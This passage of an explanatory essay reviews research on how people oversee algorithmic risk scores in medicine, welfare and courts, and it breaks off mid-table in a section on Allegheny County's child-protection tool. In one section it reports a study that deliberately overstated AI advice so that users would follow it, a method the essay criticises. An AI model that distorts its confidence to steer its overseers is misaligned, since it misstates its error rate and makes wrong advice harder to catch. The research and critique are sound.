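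Underweighting of this kind wastes information, but it cannot explain why the model made some diagnoses worse, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer. The harm came from a second mistake, treating the model's prediction as independent evidence when it was based on the same X-ray the radiologist had read. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the risk at 60%, and the model then gives 30%. That may be well above the base rate, so on its own it would be a reason for concern. But the radiologist has already counted the shadow, so the model's lower figure for the same image is a reason to lower the estimate. When the model's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates after seeing it, while perfect reasoning would have lowered them.

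In about 23% of assessments, ignoring the overlap would lead a radiologist to update in the wrong direction, and the model's help moved these assessments 4 percentage points further from the specialists' opinion. In another 25%, ignoring it would lead the radiologist in the right direction but not too far, and the help moved these nearly 10 points closer. The rest got slightly worse, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Given these mistakes, the researchers calculate that most cases would be best left to either the radiologist or the model alone.

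The welfare official with the employer's letter faces the same problem, but sees the score before the new evidence. Both people have to work out what the second source adds to the first. A short course would probably not fix this, since the radiologists had training materials on the model and fifty example cases, and hardly any reported being confused by the model.

### Do people use scores too little or too much?

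*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on belief updating, also found that people gave AI advice too little weight, and it compares its results with the radiologists'. Its participants saw recommendations in words instead of probabilities, and they kept their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

Other radiologists have given AI suggestions too much weight. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong category presented as the AI's suggestion. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of cases correctly, compared with 79.7% when the suggestions were correct. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%.

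Both results can be true because the mammogram readers saw a finished category they could adopt unchanged, while the chest radiologists saw a probability and had to report one of their own. The 0.26 weight is also an average across chest radiologists who behaved very differently from one another, and 48% of them improved with the model's help. Agarwal and colleagues cite two follow-ups that tried to predict who benefits. Yu and colleagues (2024) found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy was a reliable predictor. Martin (2026) found larger gains among radiologists who had a realistic idea of their own accuracy. An office that warned all its staff against trusting the score too much would therefore give some of them the wrong advice.

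### A calibrated score can defeat a sensible user

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even someone who uses a calibrated score sensibly may be unable to make the best decisions with it. By "sensibly" they mean that a higher score or a stronger belief of the user's own never makes the user less willing to act. For example, an official who would suspend a claim with a score of 0.6 and a mild suspicion would also suspend it with a score of 0.8 and a strong suspicion.

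Suppose a welfare office uses only two risk scores, 0.4 and 0.6, and its officials form either a weak or a strong suspicion about each claim before seeing its score. The four combinations of score and suspicion are equally common, and the office wants to suspend claims whose true risk is above 0.5.

| | Weak suspicion | Strong suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.4 | true risk 0.10 | true risk 0.70 |
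| Score 0.6 | true risk 0.85 | true risk 0.35 |

The scores are calibrated, since the risks average 0.40 in the first row and 0.60 in the second. The officials' suspicions are also informative, since the average risk is 0.525 when suspicion is strong and 0.475 when it is weak. But strong suspicion goes with higher risk in the first row and lower risk in the second. This could happen if untidy files make officials suspicious. At a score of 0.4, an untidy file may hide undeclared work. At 0.6, it may belong to someone who conscientiously reports every change in working hours and whose score is high only because their income varies.

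The best rule is to suspend the claims with a risk of 0.70 or 0.85 and pay the other two kinds. It is right 90%, 70%, 85% and 65% of the time in the four cells, or 77.5% overall. But it requires the official to suspend a strongly suspected claim with a score of 0.4 and pay one with a score of 0.6, which no sensible official would do without having seen the table. Without the table, the best a sensible official can do is suspend every claim except those where both score and suspicion are low, which is right 70% of the time. Following the score alone is right 60% of the time.

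Under Bayes' rule, a strong suspicion multiplies the odds of overpayment by 3.5 when the score is 0.4, but by about 0.36 when it is 0.6. An official who gives a strong suspicion the same weight at both scores will therefore misjudge the odds for at least one of them.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that there are infinitely many situations like this. The problem can arise even if the score exactly equals the true risk given everything on record, because the official's belief also depends on things that are not on record. They do not show how often the problem arises in practice. Calibration does not indicate this either, because the average outcome for each score can hide any pattern among the cases with that score.

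### Human alignment

The condition that rules out such a table is called human alignment. If H is the strength of the person's belief before seeing the score, then for any two scores r ≤ r′ and any two levels of belief h ≤ h′,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, H = h) ≤ P(Y = 1 | R = r′, H = h′)

The condition is that the true risk never falls when the score and the strength of the belief each rise or stay the same. The table breaks this condition because, under strong suspicion, the risk drops from 0.70 to 0.35 when the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

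If the condition holds, at least one sensible rule is as good as any rule based on the score and the person's belief. If violations are no larger than α, apart from a small share of cases, some sensible rule is close to the best one. With 1 point for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, the shortfall is at most 2.5α. The actual shortfall can be much smaller. For the largest violation in the table, 0.50, the limit is 1.25, which is uninformative because no shortfall can exceed 1, but the actual shortfall is 0.075.

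Alignment guarantees that a good rule exists, but the official still has to find it. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment makes the best rule faster to learn, and finds in data from two studies that assuming alignment can help even when it holds only roughly. An aligned score may also be of little use. A score of 0.165 for every claim would be aligned with any official whose stronger suspicions corresponded to higher risk, but it would not help the official tell risky claims from safe ones.

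An office can achieve alignment by recalibrating the score separately for each level of suspicion among officials. Officials first record how suspicious they are. The office then looks up past claims with the same score and level of suspicion, and displays the share that were overpaid. In the example, the official would see 0.10, 0.70, 0.85 or 0.35. Each number is the true risk at that level of suspicion, so a higher number always means a higher risk, and a cut-off at 0.5 is right 77.5% of the time.

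This is the calibration by group that Petersen and colleagues ask for, with levels of belief in place of groups of claimants. It also requires a lot of data, because every combination of score and belief needs enough past claims with known outcomes. With three levels of suspicion, the office's 100 claims at a score of 0.70 would leave about 33 for each level.

Once the score includes the official's suspicion, the official must avoid counting that suspicion again. If a strongly suspected claim now shows 0.35, an official who thinks a strong hunch multiplies the odds by 3.5 would put the risk at 0.65 and suspend the claim. The safe course is to follow the score, but then the software combines the evidence and the official's suspicion is one of its inputs. Two officials who feel differently about the same claim would also see different scores, and somebody would have to explain the difference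 to the claimant.

The method improves decisions only if people's beliefs carry information that the score lacks. Some evidence suggests that confidence, at least, is informative. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that people were more accurate on the answers they felt surer about, with a correlation of 0.48 within each person. Confidence is less useful for comparing one person with another. In Green and Chen's experiments, the more confident participants were never more accurate, and in two groups they were less accurate. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers shifts towards the confidence that an AI displays. If officials' suspicions shifted in the same way, an office would have to keep collecting new data to recalibrate its scores.

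### What happened in a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez produced the first evidence on alignment by analysing data that others had collected, about 15,000 answers from 471 people. Each person did one of four tasks with a model's advice, such as naming the city in a photograph or the period of a painting. People's confidence in an outcome rose with the model's, whatever they had thought beforehand, as a sensible user's would. Alignment was nearly perfect only in the city task, which was also the only task where people with advice did better than the model alone.

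This fits the theory, but the four tasks differ in many ways besides alignment. Among the other three, the size of the violations was a poor guide to how far people fell short of the model. The largest violation was about 0.30 in the income prediction task and 0.06 in the paintings task, yet people with advice fell 0.1 points short of the model's AUROC (on a scale of 100) on income and 4.7 points short on paintings. The researchers asked for an experiment that would vary alignment within a single task.

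Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran a study with 703 participants, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. The participant also stated how likely red was, then saw an AI's probability of red and could change both answers. A correct final guess earned a point worth £0.12, and a wrong one lost a point.

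The researchers designed the AI to be calibrated. Each probability it gave applied to two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the AI's figure implied and one with fewer by the same amount. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which 21 cards people saw. One group saw a fair sample. A second saw a sample that exaggerated the pile's difference from the AI's figure. A third saw a misleading sample, with extra black cards from the redder piles and extra red cards from the blacker ones. As a result, at any given AI figure, people tended to believe in red more strongly when it was less likely. A fourth group saw the same misleading samples, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's probability separately for each of four levels of belief, using data from 302 other participants.

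| Cards shown | Largest violation of alignment |
|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 |
| Exaggerated sample | 0.10 |
| Misleading sample | 0.20 |
| Misleading sample, recalibrated AI | 0.12 |

The study measured how often people's final guess matched the more common colour in the pile. When their first guess was wrong, people in the two well-aligned groups ended up with the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the misleading group. Recalibration raised the rate of correct final guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for that gain was strong when the first guess was right but weak when it was wrong, which is when people most needed help.

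The small figure is more relevant to a welfare office. The researchers produced the large difference by changing what people saw of the pile, without changing the AI's probabilities. An office can't give its officials better evidence for their hunches by redesigning a score, but it can recalibrate the score, which is what the fourth group tested. Recalibration removed only part of the misalignment. The researchers expect a larger effect from finer levels or more data, but nobody has shown this yet.

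The theorem does not fully explain the large difference either. The researchers calculated the best result that a sensible user could have achieved in each group, and it hardly varied, but people in some groups came closer to it than people in others. This may be because the AI disagreed with wrong first guesses more often in the well-aligned groups, which gave people more chances to correct themselves.

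Playing cards also differs greatly from assessing benefit claims. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 100 papers and noted that artificial tasks let researchers control confounding factors, but the results may not generalise to real applications. Card players had one kind of evidence, which they could count, and learned the answer within seconds. A caseworker's evidence includes a letter, a phone call and a memory of similar claimants. The answer may take months to arrive or never come, and a mistake can stop someone's income. Unlike the card players, the caseworker can also put off the decision and ask for more documents.

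The logical point carries over, because it depends only on how scores, beliefs and outcomes are related. An office could check its own score by having officials record how suspicious they are of a claim before they see the score, then comparing outcomes for each combination of suspicion and score. It would need to investigate some claims at random, since otherwise it would know the outcomes only of claims that already looked suspicious.

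### Overstating the score on purpose

If people give a model too little weight, a designer could make the model sound more certain than it is. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They first recorded how people changed their answers after seeing advice in four tasks, the same ones that the alignment study later used. People left their answer alone about half the time. From these data, the researchers built a model of human behaviour and used it to find the distortion of the advice that would lead to the best final answers. If A is the logarithm of the advice's odds, people saw the probability

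g(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sign(A)(α|A| + β)))

With α = 1 and β = 0, this is the original probability. A larger β moves all advice further from 50% without changing which answer it favours. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, a welfare score of 0.70 would appear as 0.86 and a score of 0.30 as 0.14.

The researchers tested the distorted advice on 50 new people in the United States for each task, half of whom saw the original advice. Accuracy rose in nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, it rose by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The advice, which stood in for an AI's, came from the averaged answers of earlier participants. It was right more often than the people who received it, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have raised their accuracy. The gains were largest in the two tasks where the advice was best.

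An obvious objection to distorting the score is that it steers the overseer. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead its user, and they say the method isn't suitable for practical use. The objection is especially serious for oversight, because the overseer is there to catch the model's errors, and the distortion makes wrong advice more persuasive as well as right advice. The distorted score also misstates how often the model is wrong. An official who sees 0.86 on each of 100 flagged claims will expect 14 of them to be sound, when 30 are.

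A single distortion would also not suit everyone. The radiologists gave the model's evidence an average weight of only 0.26, so to correct for this a designer would have to present evidence that doubles the odds as if it multiplied them by 14. That would badly mislead a radiologist who already gave the model its proper weight. People may also learn that the numbers are inflated and discount them, but the experiment was too short to examine this. Recalibrating within levels of belief also changes the number, but each number displayed is still a true frequency, and an office could tell its officials exactly what it had done.

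## Who decides what risk justifies action

Suppose a welfare official has read the file, allowed for the employer's letter and estimated a 0.70 probability that a claim is overpaid. The official still has to decide whether to suspend the payment. That depends on how bad it is to suspend a correct payment compared with continuing an overpayment, and the official cannot learn this from past claims.

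### From the costs of error to a cut-off

Let C_FP be the cost of suspending a sound claim (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of continuing to pay an overpaid one (a false negative). By the comparison of expected costs used earlier, suspending a claim with risk R is the cheaper choice when (1 − R) × C_FP is less than R × C_FN, which is the same as

R > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5 and the office suspends the 100 claims at 0.70. If a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed overpayment, the cut-off is 0.8 and the office suspends no claims on the score alone. The table shows the total harm under three policies for the office's 1,000 claims, counting each missed overpayment as 1.

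| A wrongful suspension is | Cut-off | Suspend nobody | Suspend claims at 0.70 | Suspend claims at 0.30 and 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter as bad | 0.2 | 165 | 102.5 | **77.5** |
| equally bad | 0.5 | 165 | **125** | 205 |
| four times as bad | 0.8 | **165** | 215 | 715 |

Officials can disagree substantially about how bad each kind of error is and still make the same decisions. Anyone who thinks a wrongful suspension is between about 0.43 and 2.33 times as bad as a missed overpayment will suspend the same 100 claims, because their cut-off will fall between 0.30 and 0.70.

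More evidence can also make action worthwhile under a strict cut-off. Among the claims at 0.70, the 72 without an employer's letter had a risk of 0.88. An office with a cut-off of 0.8 could ask for letters for the claims at 0.70 and suspend only the ones without a letter, which would reduce its total cost from 165 to 138.

The formula works only if the score is calibrated. A display that showed 0.70 as 0.86, like the deliberately overstated advice described earlier, would push all 100 claims over a cut-off of 0.8. Courts often can't check a score's calibration. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that very few validation studies of criminal-justice tools report calibration.

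The formula also assumes that acting prevents the harm. This is roughly true of a suspension, which stops an overpayment, but less clear for bail. Suppose two defendants each have a 0.40 risk of missing court if released without conditions. Cash bail would reduce the first defendant's risk to 0.10 but leave the second's unchanged, so bail is useful only for the first, even though both have the same score. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to risk scores in general. The researchers sort defendants into four groups by whether they would be rearrested with and without cash bail. "Safe" defendants would not be rearrested either way, and "hopeless" ones would be rearrested either way. Bail prevents a rearrest in the "preventable" group and causes one in the "backlash" group. A conventional score estimates only what happens without bail, so it can't separate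 the preventable cases from the hopeless ones. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, but it is possible to estimate how bail changes the risk for similar people.

### What a recommendation has already decided

An official who sees a risk score of 0.70 can decline to suspend because a wrongful suspension seems four times worse than a missed overpayment. A recommendation to "suspend" already depends on some ratio between those two costs, which the official usually isn't told. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

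Kentucky shows how much the choice of cut-off can matter. From March 2011 to June 2013, the state used a checklist that scored each arrested person's risk of missing court or being rearrested before trial from 0 to 24. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), this covered 90% of cases, although judges had been releasing only 32% on such terms. Using the same predictions, the legislature could have matched what judges were already doing by recommending release only for scores below 4, or called for more money bail than before by setting the cut-off at 2.

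The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool used in dozens of US jurisdictions, explicitly separates scoring risk from deciding how to act on it. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and adds a yes/no flag for violence. The scoring rules are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction turns the scores into a recommendation using its own formula, which reflects its resources and how much risk it will tolerate.

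A probability lets the official decide what risk justifies action, but doesn't ensure that they do. An official who uses 0.5 as the natural cut-off has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that acting wrongly and wrongly failing to act are equally bad. A label such as "moderate" is even less useful, because the official can't compare it with a cut-off of 0.8. Judges in Kentucky heard the label over the phone, but not the number of points.

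### The case for fixed cut-offs

If each caseworker chooses a cut-off, a claimant's income depends on which caseworker handles the claim. A caseworker with a cut-off of 0.2 would suspend 300 of the 1,000 claims, and a colleague with a cut-off of 0.8 would suspend none. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) describe the hope that data-driven tools will standardise decisions about detention and sentencing. Decisions can still vary if officials have discretion over how to use the tools. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that judges in Virginia, often held up as a national model, varied widely in how they used risk assessments and disagreed about whether to use them at all.

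Discretion also leaves room for bias. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. A binding rule would have removed that difference but kept any error in the scores.

There is also a democratic argument that voters should be able to remove whoever decides how many wrongful suspensions a country should accept to stop one overpayment. A caseworker has no better claim to make that decision than anyone else. Publishing the cut-off also gives critics a specific rule to challenge.

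The main weakness of a fixed cut-off is that the same action can harm some people more than others. A suspension may inconvenience a claimant with savings but lead to eviction for one without. A fixed cut-off treats these harms as equal, while an official who has spoken to the claimants knows that they differ.

An office could accept these arguments and still show officials a probability. It could publish its default cut-off and the weighting of errors behind it, for example "we regard one wrongful suspension as equal to four missed overpayments". An official who saw both the score and the weighting could depart from the default for a stated reason, such as an imminent eviction. The office could then check whether officials gave such reasons more often for some groups than for others. This seems better than showing only a flag or letting officials set their own private cut-offs, but it relies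 on officials using the score without letting it change their priorities.

### Does seeing a score change people's priorities?

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 people recruited online. About half read about defendants awaiting trial, and the rest read about applicants for government home improvement loans. Both tasks involve more than risk, because a court has to respect a defendant's liberty and a government loan scheme exists partly to help people whom banks turn down. Some participants saw a model's estimate of the risk, rounded to the nearest 10%, with no recommendation.

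A score could change decisions by changing how risky people think a case is or how much risk they will accept. To separate these effects, Green and Chen asked a quarter of participants to estimate risks and the others to decide whether to detain the defendant or refuse the loan. No one did both, because estimating a risk would have drawn attention to it. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each case as the risk that the deciders perceived, with separate averages for people who saw the score and people who didn't. They then compared decisions made with and without the score at the same perceived risk.

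For loans, the score made people more cautious. When the perceived risk of default was 30%, participants without the score refused 8.7% of applicants and those with it refused 18.8%. Participants had also overestimated the risk, and the score lowered their average estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%. In the researchers' simulations, refusals fell from about 22% to 15% if people's attitude to risk stayed the same, but were 23% when the change in attitude was included.

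In decisions about defendants, seeing the score made people weigh risk more heavily. It lowered the chance of detention by about 6 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30%, and raised it by about 9 at 60%. Detention fell overall, but by less for Black defendants than for white ones. Green and Chen estimate that this shift in weighing risk widened the racial gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Participants seemed unaware of any change, and those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

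The result for defendants may have a less worrying explanation. According to the coefficients Green and Chen report, the risk at which participants were equally likely to detain or release barely changed, from about 46% to 45%, but decisions switched more sharply around that point. People who see the same score probably make more similar estimates of risk, so the average estimate becomes a better guide to what each person believes. Decisions would then appear to follow risk more closely even if nobody's priorities had changed. Green and Chen rule out the related explanation that participants merely became more confident in their estimates.

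This can't explain the loan result, since more similar estimates should have reduced refusals of low-risk applicants. But participants may have been refusing the weakest-looking applicants, about a fifth of the total, whatever the numbers were, which would also keep refusals near 22%. Either way, correcting people's view of the risk did not produce the decisions that their earlier choices implied. The participants were lay people deciding about strangers on a screen, so the experiment shows that a probability alone can have this effect, but doesn't show how often it does in an office or a court.

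### What studies of real courts compare

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The studies differ in what the judges received and in how the researchers isolated the tool's effect.

| Place and period | What judges received | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2011–2013 | A risk label, and from June 2011 a recommendation | Before and after the recommendation |
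| Virginia, 2000–2004 | A score tied to a sentencing recommendation | Before and after the state adopted the tool |
| Dane County, Wisconsin, 2017–2019 | PSA scores and a recommendation | Cases with and without the PSA, at random |
| Four counties in Utah | PSA scores and a recommendation | Defendants with and without the PSA, at random |
| A US city, from October 2016 | An algorithm's recommendation | Judges who received similar cases |

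None of these courts gave judges a probability without a label or a recommendation. The studies are therefore much better evidence about recommendations than about whether a plain probability leaves the human to choose the cut-off.

### Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Within a day of an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge and described the case, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. A reform in June 2011 changed the recommendation to judges and required the officer to mention the risk level. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

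Megan Stevenson, who published the first study of the reform in 2018, found that the effect faded. Release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, The Intercept (2020) reported, but more than half of the gain had gone by early 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Actual release from jail changed less. Some of the people who no longer had to pay bail would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway. Release of low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

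The state's judges still differed under a common default. Before the reform, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained than urban and suburban ones, according to Stevenson's figures in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). Rural courts responded more strongly to the reform, and over time the gap shrank and then reversed.

Albright used the same reform to isolate the effect of the recommendation in about 131,000 cases, all scored in the same way. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31% among low- and moderate-risk cases, relative to high-risk cases, for which the law recommended nothing. But some judges may not have heard the risk level before the law required it, so the label could explain part of that rise.

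Albright compared cases with a risk score of 13 (moderate) to cases with a score of 14 (high). Before the reform, scoring 13 rather than 14 raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points. After the reform, it raised the chance by 12.7 percentage points. If judges had always heard the labels before the reform, the difference of 6.2 percentage points is the effect of the recommendation. Albright estimates that they had used the labels in about 80% of cases, which puts the effect between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Since only 16% of cases with a score of 14 ended in release without money bail, this is an increase of 30 to 40%.

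If judges already knew the risk level, why did a recommendation based on it change their decisions? Albright's answer is that it changed what an error would cost *them*. In this model, a judge requires money when

P(misconduct if released) × cost of misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention

This has the same form as the welfare office's rule, except that the harm is to the judge's reputation. Everyone can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have been safe to release. This pushes judges towards harshness. A recommendation to release lets the judge point to the law if the outcome is bad, which reduces the blame and so raises the level of risk the judge will accept.

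The data fit this account, but they fit others too. Judges may have felt a duty to follow the legislature, or may have preferred not to explain themselves on a short call. All three explanations imply that a recommendation can change a cut-off without adding any information about the defendant.

The threat of blame can also make judges more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

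### Virginia

Virginia introduced a statewide risk assessment for sentencing in 2002. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the assessment but often departed from its recommendations, and that it did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In an earlier version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) reported that people with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

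Judges systematically departed from the tool, which suggests they had aims besides preventing crime. Age is the clearest example. Young people reoffend more, so a risk tool gives them higher scores, but a judge may consider a 20-year-old less to blame for the same crime. The Washington Informer reported that after the state adopted the tool, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences grew 12% longer relative to those of older defendants.

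The judges' leniency reduced this effect. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the recommendations. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* summarises the result: fewer people would have been locked up, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young defendants' sentences would have grown longer relative to other people's. We can't tell from the reoffending rate whether the judges were right to depart from the tool. Someone who thinks youth reduces blame will see many of the judges' overrides as good decisions, even if the people they spared were riskier.

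### Outcomes that nobody observes

A judge's errors are hard to count even when everyone agrees on what an error is. If a judge releases a defendant who then misses court, the mistake is on record, but there is no record of whether a defendant required to post bail would have turned up without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decision determines which outcomes they see.

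A randomised trial avoids part of the problem. For example, a court hearing 1,000 cases could show judges the score in a random half of them.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 500 | 500 |
| Released, then misconduct | 60 | 62 |
| Released, no misconduct | 240 | 258 |

Let N be the unknown number of defendants in each half who would behave if released. Randomisation makes N about the same in both. Without the score, judges wrongly release 60 people and wrongly require bail from N − 240, so they make N − 180 errors. With the score, they make 62 + N − 258, or N − 196. N cancels out when we subtract, leaving 16 fewer errors with the score. The same subtraction works if one kind of error counts for more than the other. In both cases, the score must affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so defendants must not learn whether the judge saw it.

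Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used this logic in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) to analyse a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. An independent court administrator calculated the PSA for every case over 30 months but put it in the file only when the case number was even (*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, 2025). The trial's first paper, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), set out a general method for such experiments. Some of the same researchers ran a larger trial in Utah, which Imai and colleagues analyse. "Release" here means release without cash bail.

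| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases analysed | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| PSA recommended release | 64% | 65% |
| Judges released, without the PSA | 75% | 18% |
| Judges released, with the PSA | 74% | 24% |

The tool recommended release about equally often in Dane County and Utah, but Dane County judges released four times as large a share of defendants. The defendants and procedures differed, so the gap doesn't measure the judges' cut-offs exactly. In Utah, for example, judges decided from papers alone, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. Even so, judges in the two places probably accepted different levels of risk.

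In Dane County, judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 75.5% when they had. Seeing it did not reduce their errors. Because judges made every decision in the trial, the researchers could only calculate limits on how many errors would have resulted from always following the recommendation. The limits were still tight enough to show that this would have produced significantly more errors than the judges made when predicting missed hearings and new violent offences. The PSA tended to recommend bail for too many people who would have behaved without it. A large language model in the judges' place would also have done worse.

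The human judges in Dane County were valuable, and the score added little to their accuracy. This finding comes from interim data on fewer than 2,000 cases in one county with fairly lenient judges, which might be too few cases to reveal a small benefit.

In Utah, the PSA did change the overall level of release, but whether that was an improvement depends on how errors are weighted. Imai and colleagues gave a new offence by someone released without bail a weight of 1, then varied the weights for imposing bail, for an offence by someone who had been given bail, and for the regret at having chosen bail when release would have turned out well. As the weight for imposing bail rose, the PSA came out better under more combinations of the other weights, since it had made judges more lenient. With other weights, the data didn't show which was better, or the ranking changed. Evaluating the score therefore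 requires the same value judgement as making a decision based on it, and a headline such as "the tool improved bail decisions" may depend on weights that the defendants or their victims would reject.

The Utah analysis has to assume that the researchers know everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. They had the police affidavits and other papers the judges saw, so the assumption is more plausible than it would be for a court that holds live hearings.

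### Judges who beat the algorithm

Averages over a whole court can hide the differences between good and bad judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared individual judges with an algorithm in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Their data cover a US city from October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

The researchers had no randomised scores, but the city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behaviour of people whom lenient judges released to estimate how people whom strict judges detained would have behaved. They could then estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as a given judge. Holding the release rate fixed means the comparison tests only whether the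 judge chose the right people to release, so a lenient judge doesn't look inaccurate merely for accepting more risk.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. There is some evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic recent events.

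This looks like a strong argument for restricting overrides. It is compatible with the Dane County result, even though judges outperformed the tool there. The Dane County study counted errors at whatever release rates the judges and the PSA happened to have, and the PSA did worse partly because its recommendations were too harsh. Angelova and colleagues removed the difference in release rates and tested whether judges or the algorithm ranked defendants better. A tool can rank people well but have a badly chosen cut-off, in which case an office should change the cut-off before blaming the model or the staff.

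The test also counts only misconduct, so a judge who released a slightly riskier defendant because that person was a child's only carer would get a worse mark, though many people would call the release a good decision.

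## Whether overseers notice and correct wrong scores

Agreement rates are easy to collect, but they can be misleading evidence about oversight. Spanish police officers agreed with VioGén 95% of the time, but this figure doesn't show how often they would have reached the same conclusion alone. In the Dane County trial, which allowed that comparison, judges agreed with the PSA almost as often when they had not seen its recommendation.

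A reviewer also has to disagree with the software when it is wrong. Suppose a database fault gives 100 of the welfare office's 1,000 claims a wrong score, and each wrong score leads to a wrong recommendation, either to suspend the payment or to continue it. The other 900 recommendations are right. Two reviewers each override 50 recommendations, so both agree with the software 95% of the time. One picks them at random, and the other looks for errors.

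| | No review | Random overrides | Overrides aimed at errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 0 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 0 of 900 | 45 of 900 | 5 of 900 |
| Wrong decisions afterwards | 100 | 140 | 60 |

The agreement rate is the same for a reviewer who makes things worse and one who makes them much better. A more useful measure is

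P(override | wrong recommendation) − P(override | right recommendation)

The difference between the override rates for wrong and right recommendations is 0 for the random reviewer and about 44 percentage points for the other. When errors are rare, a reviewer with a positive difference can still create more errors than they correct. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, someone who overrode 20% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones would correct 20 errors and create 45. If all errors are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them fall on wrong recommendations.

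Even when every score is right, officials may improve on the recommendations by using information the model lacks. To test this, the office can check how many of the payments they reinstate are sound. Among the claims scored 0.70, random reinstatements would be sound 30% of the time. If officials reinstated the 28 claims with an employer's letter, 75% would be sound, which is too far above 30% to be chance.

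Testing how people respond to a faulty score is harder, because researchers need to know what the score should have been. In Pennsylvania, they had that information because of a technical fault.

### The fault in Allegheny County

Workers on Allegheny County's child-protection hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. One of its models estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years if the county investigates, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again within two years if it doesn't. The tool converts both to a scale from 1 to 20 and displays the highest number for any child in the report. If a child's foster-care score is 18 or more, the report also gets a "mandatory" flag, and the county then needs a supervisor's approval to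 decline to investigate.

For the first year and a half, some displayed scores were wrong because some of the tool's queries to the county's databases returned zero when the records held another value. A family with a long history could therefore look like one with none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to compare the decisions workers made with correct and incorrect scores.

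| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
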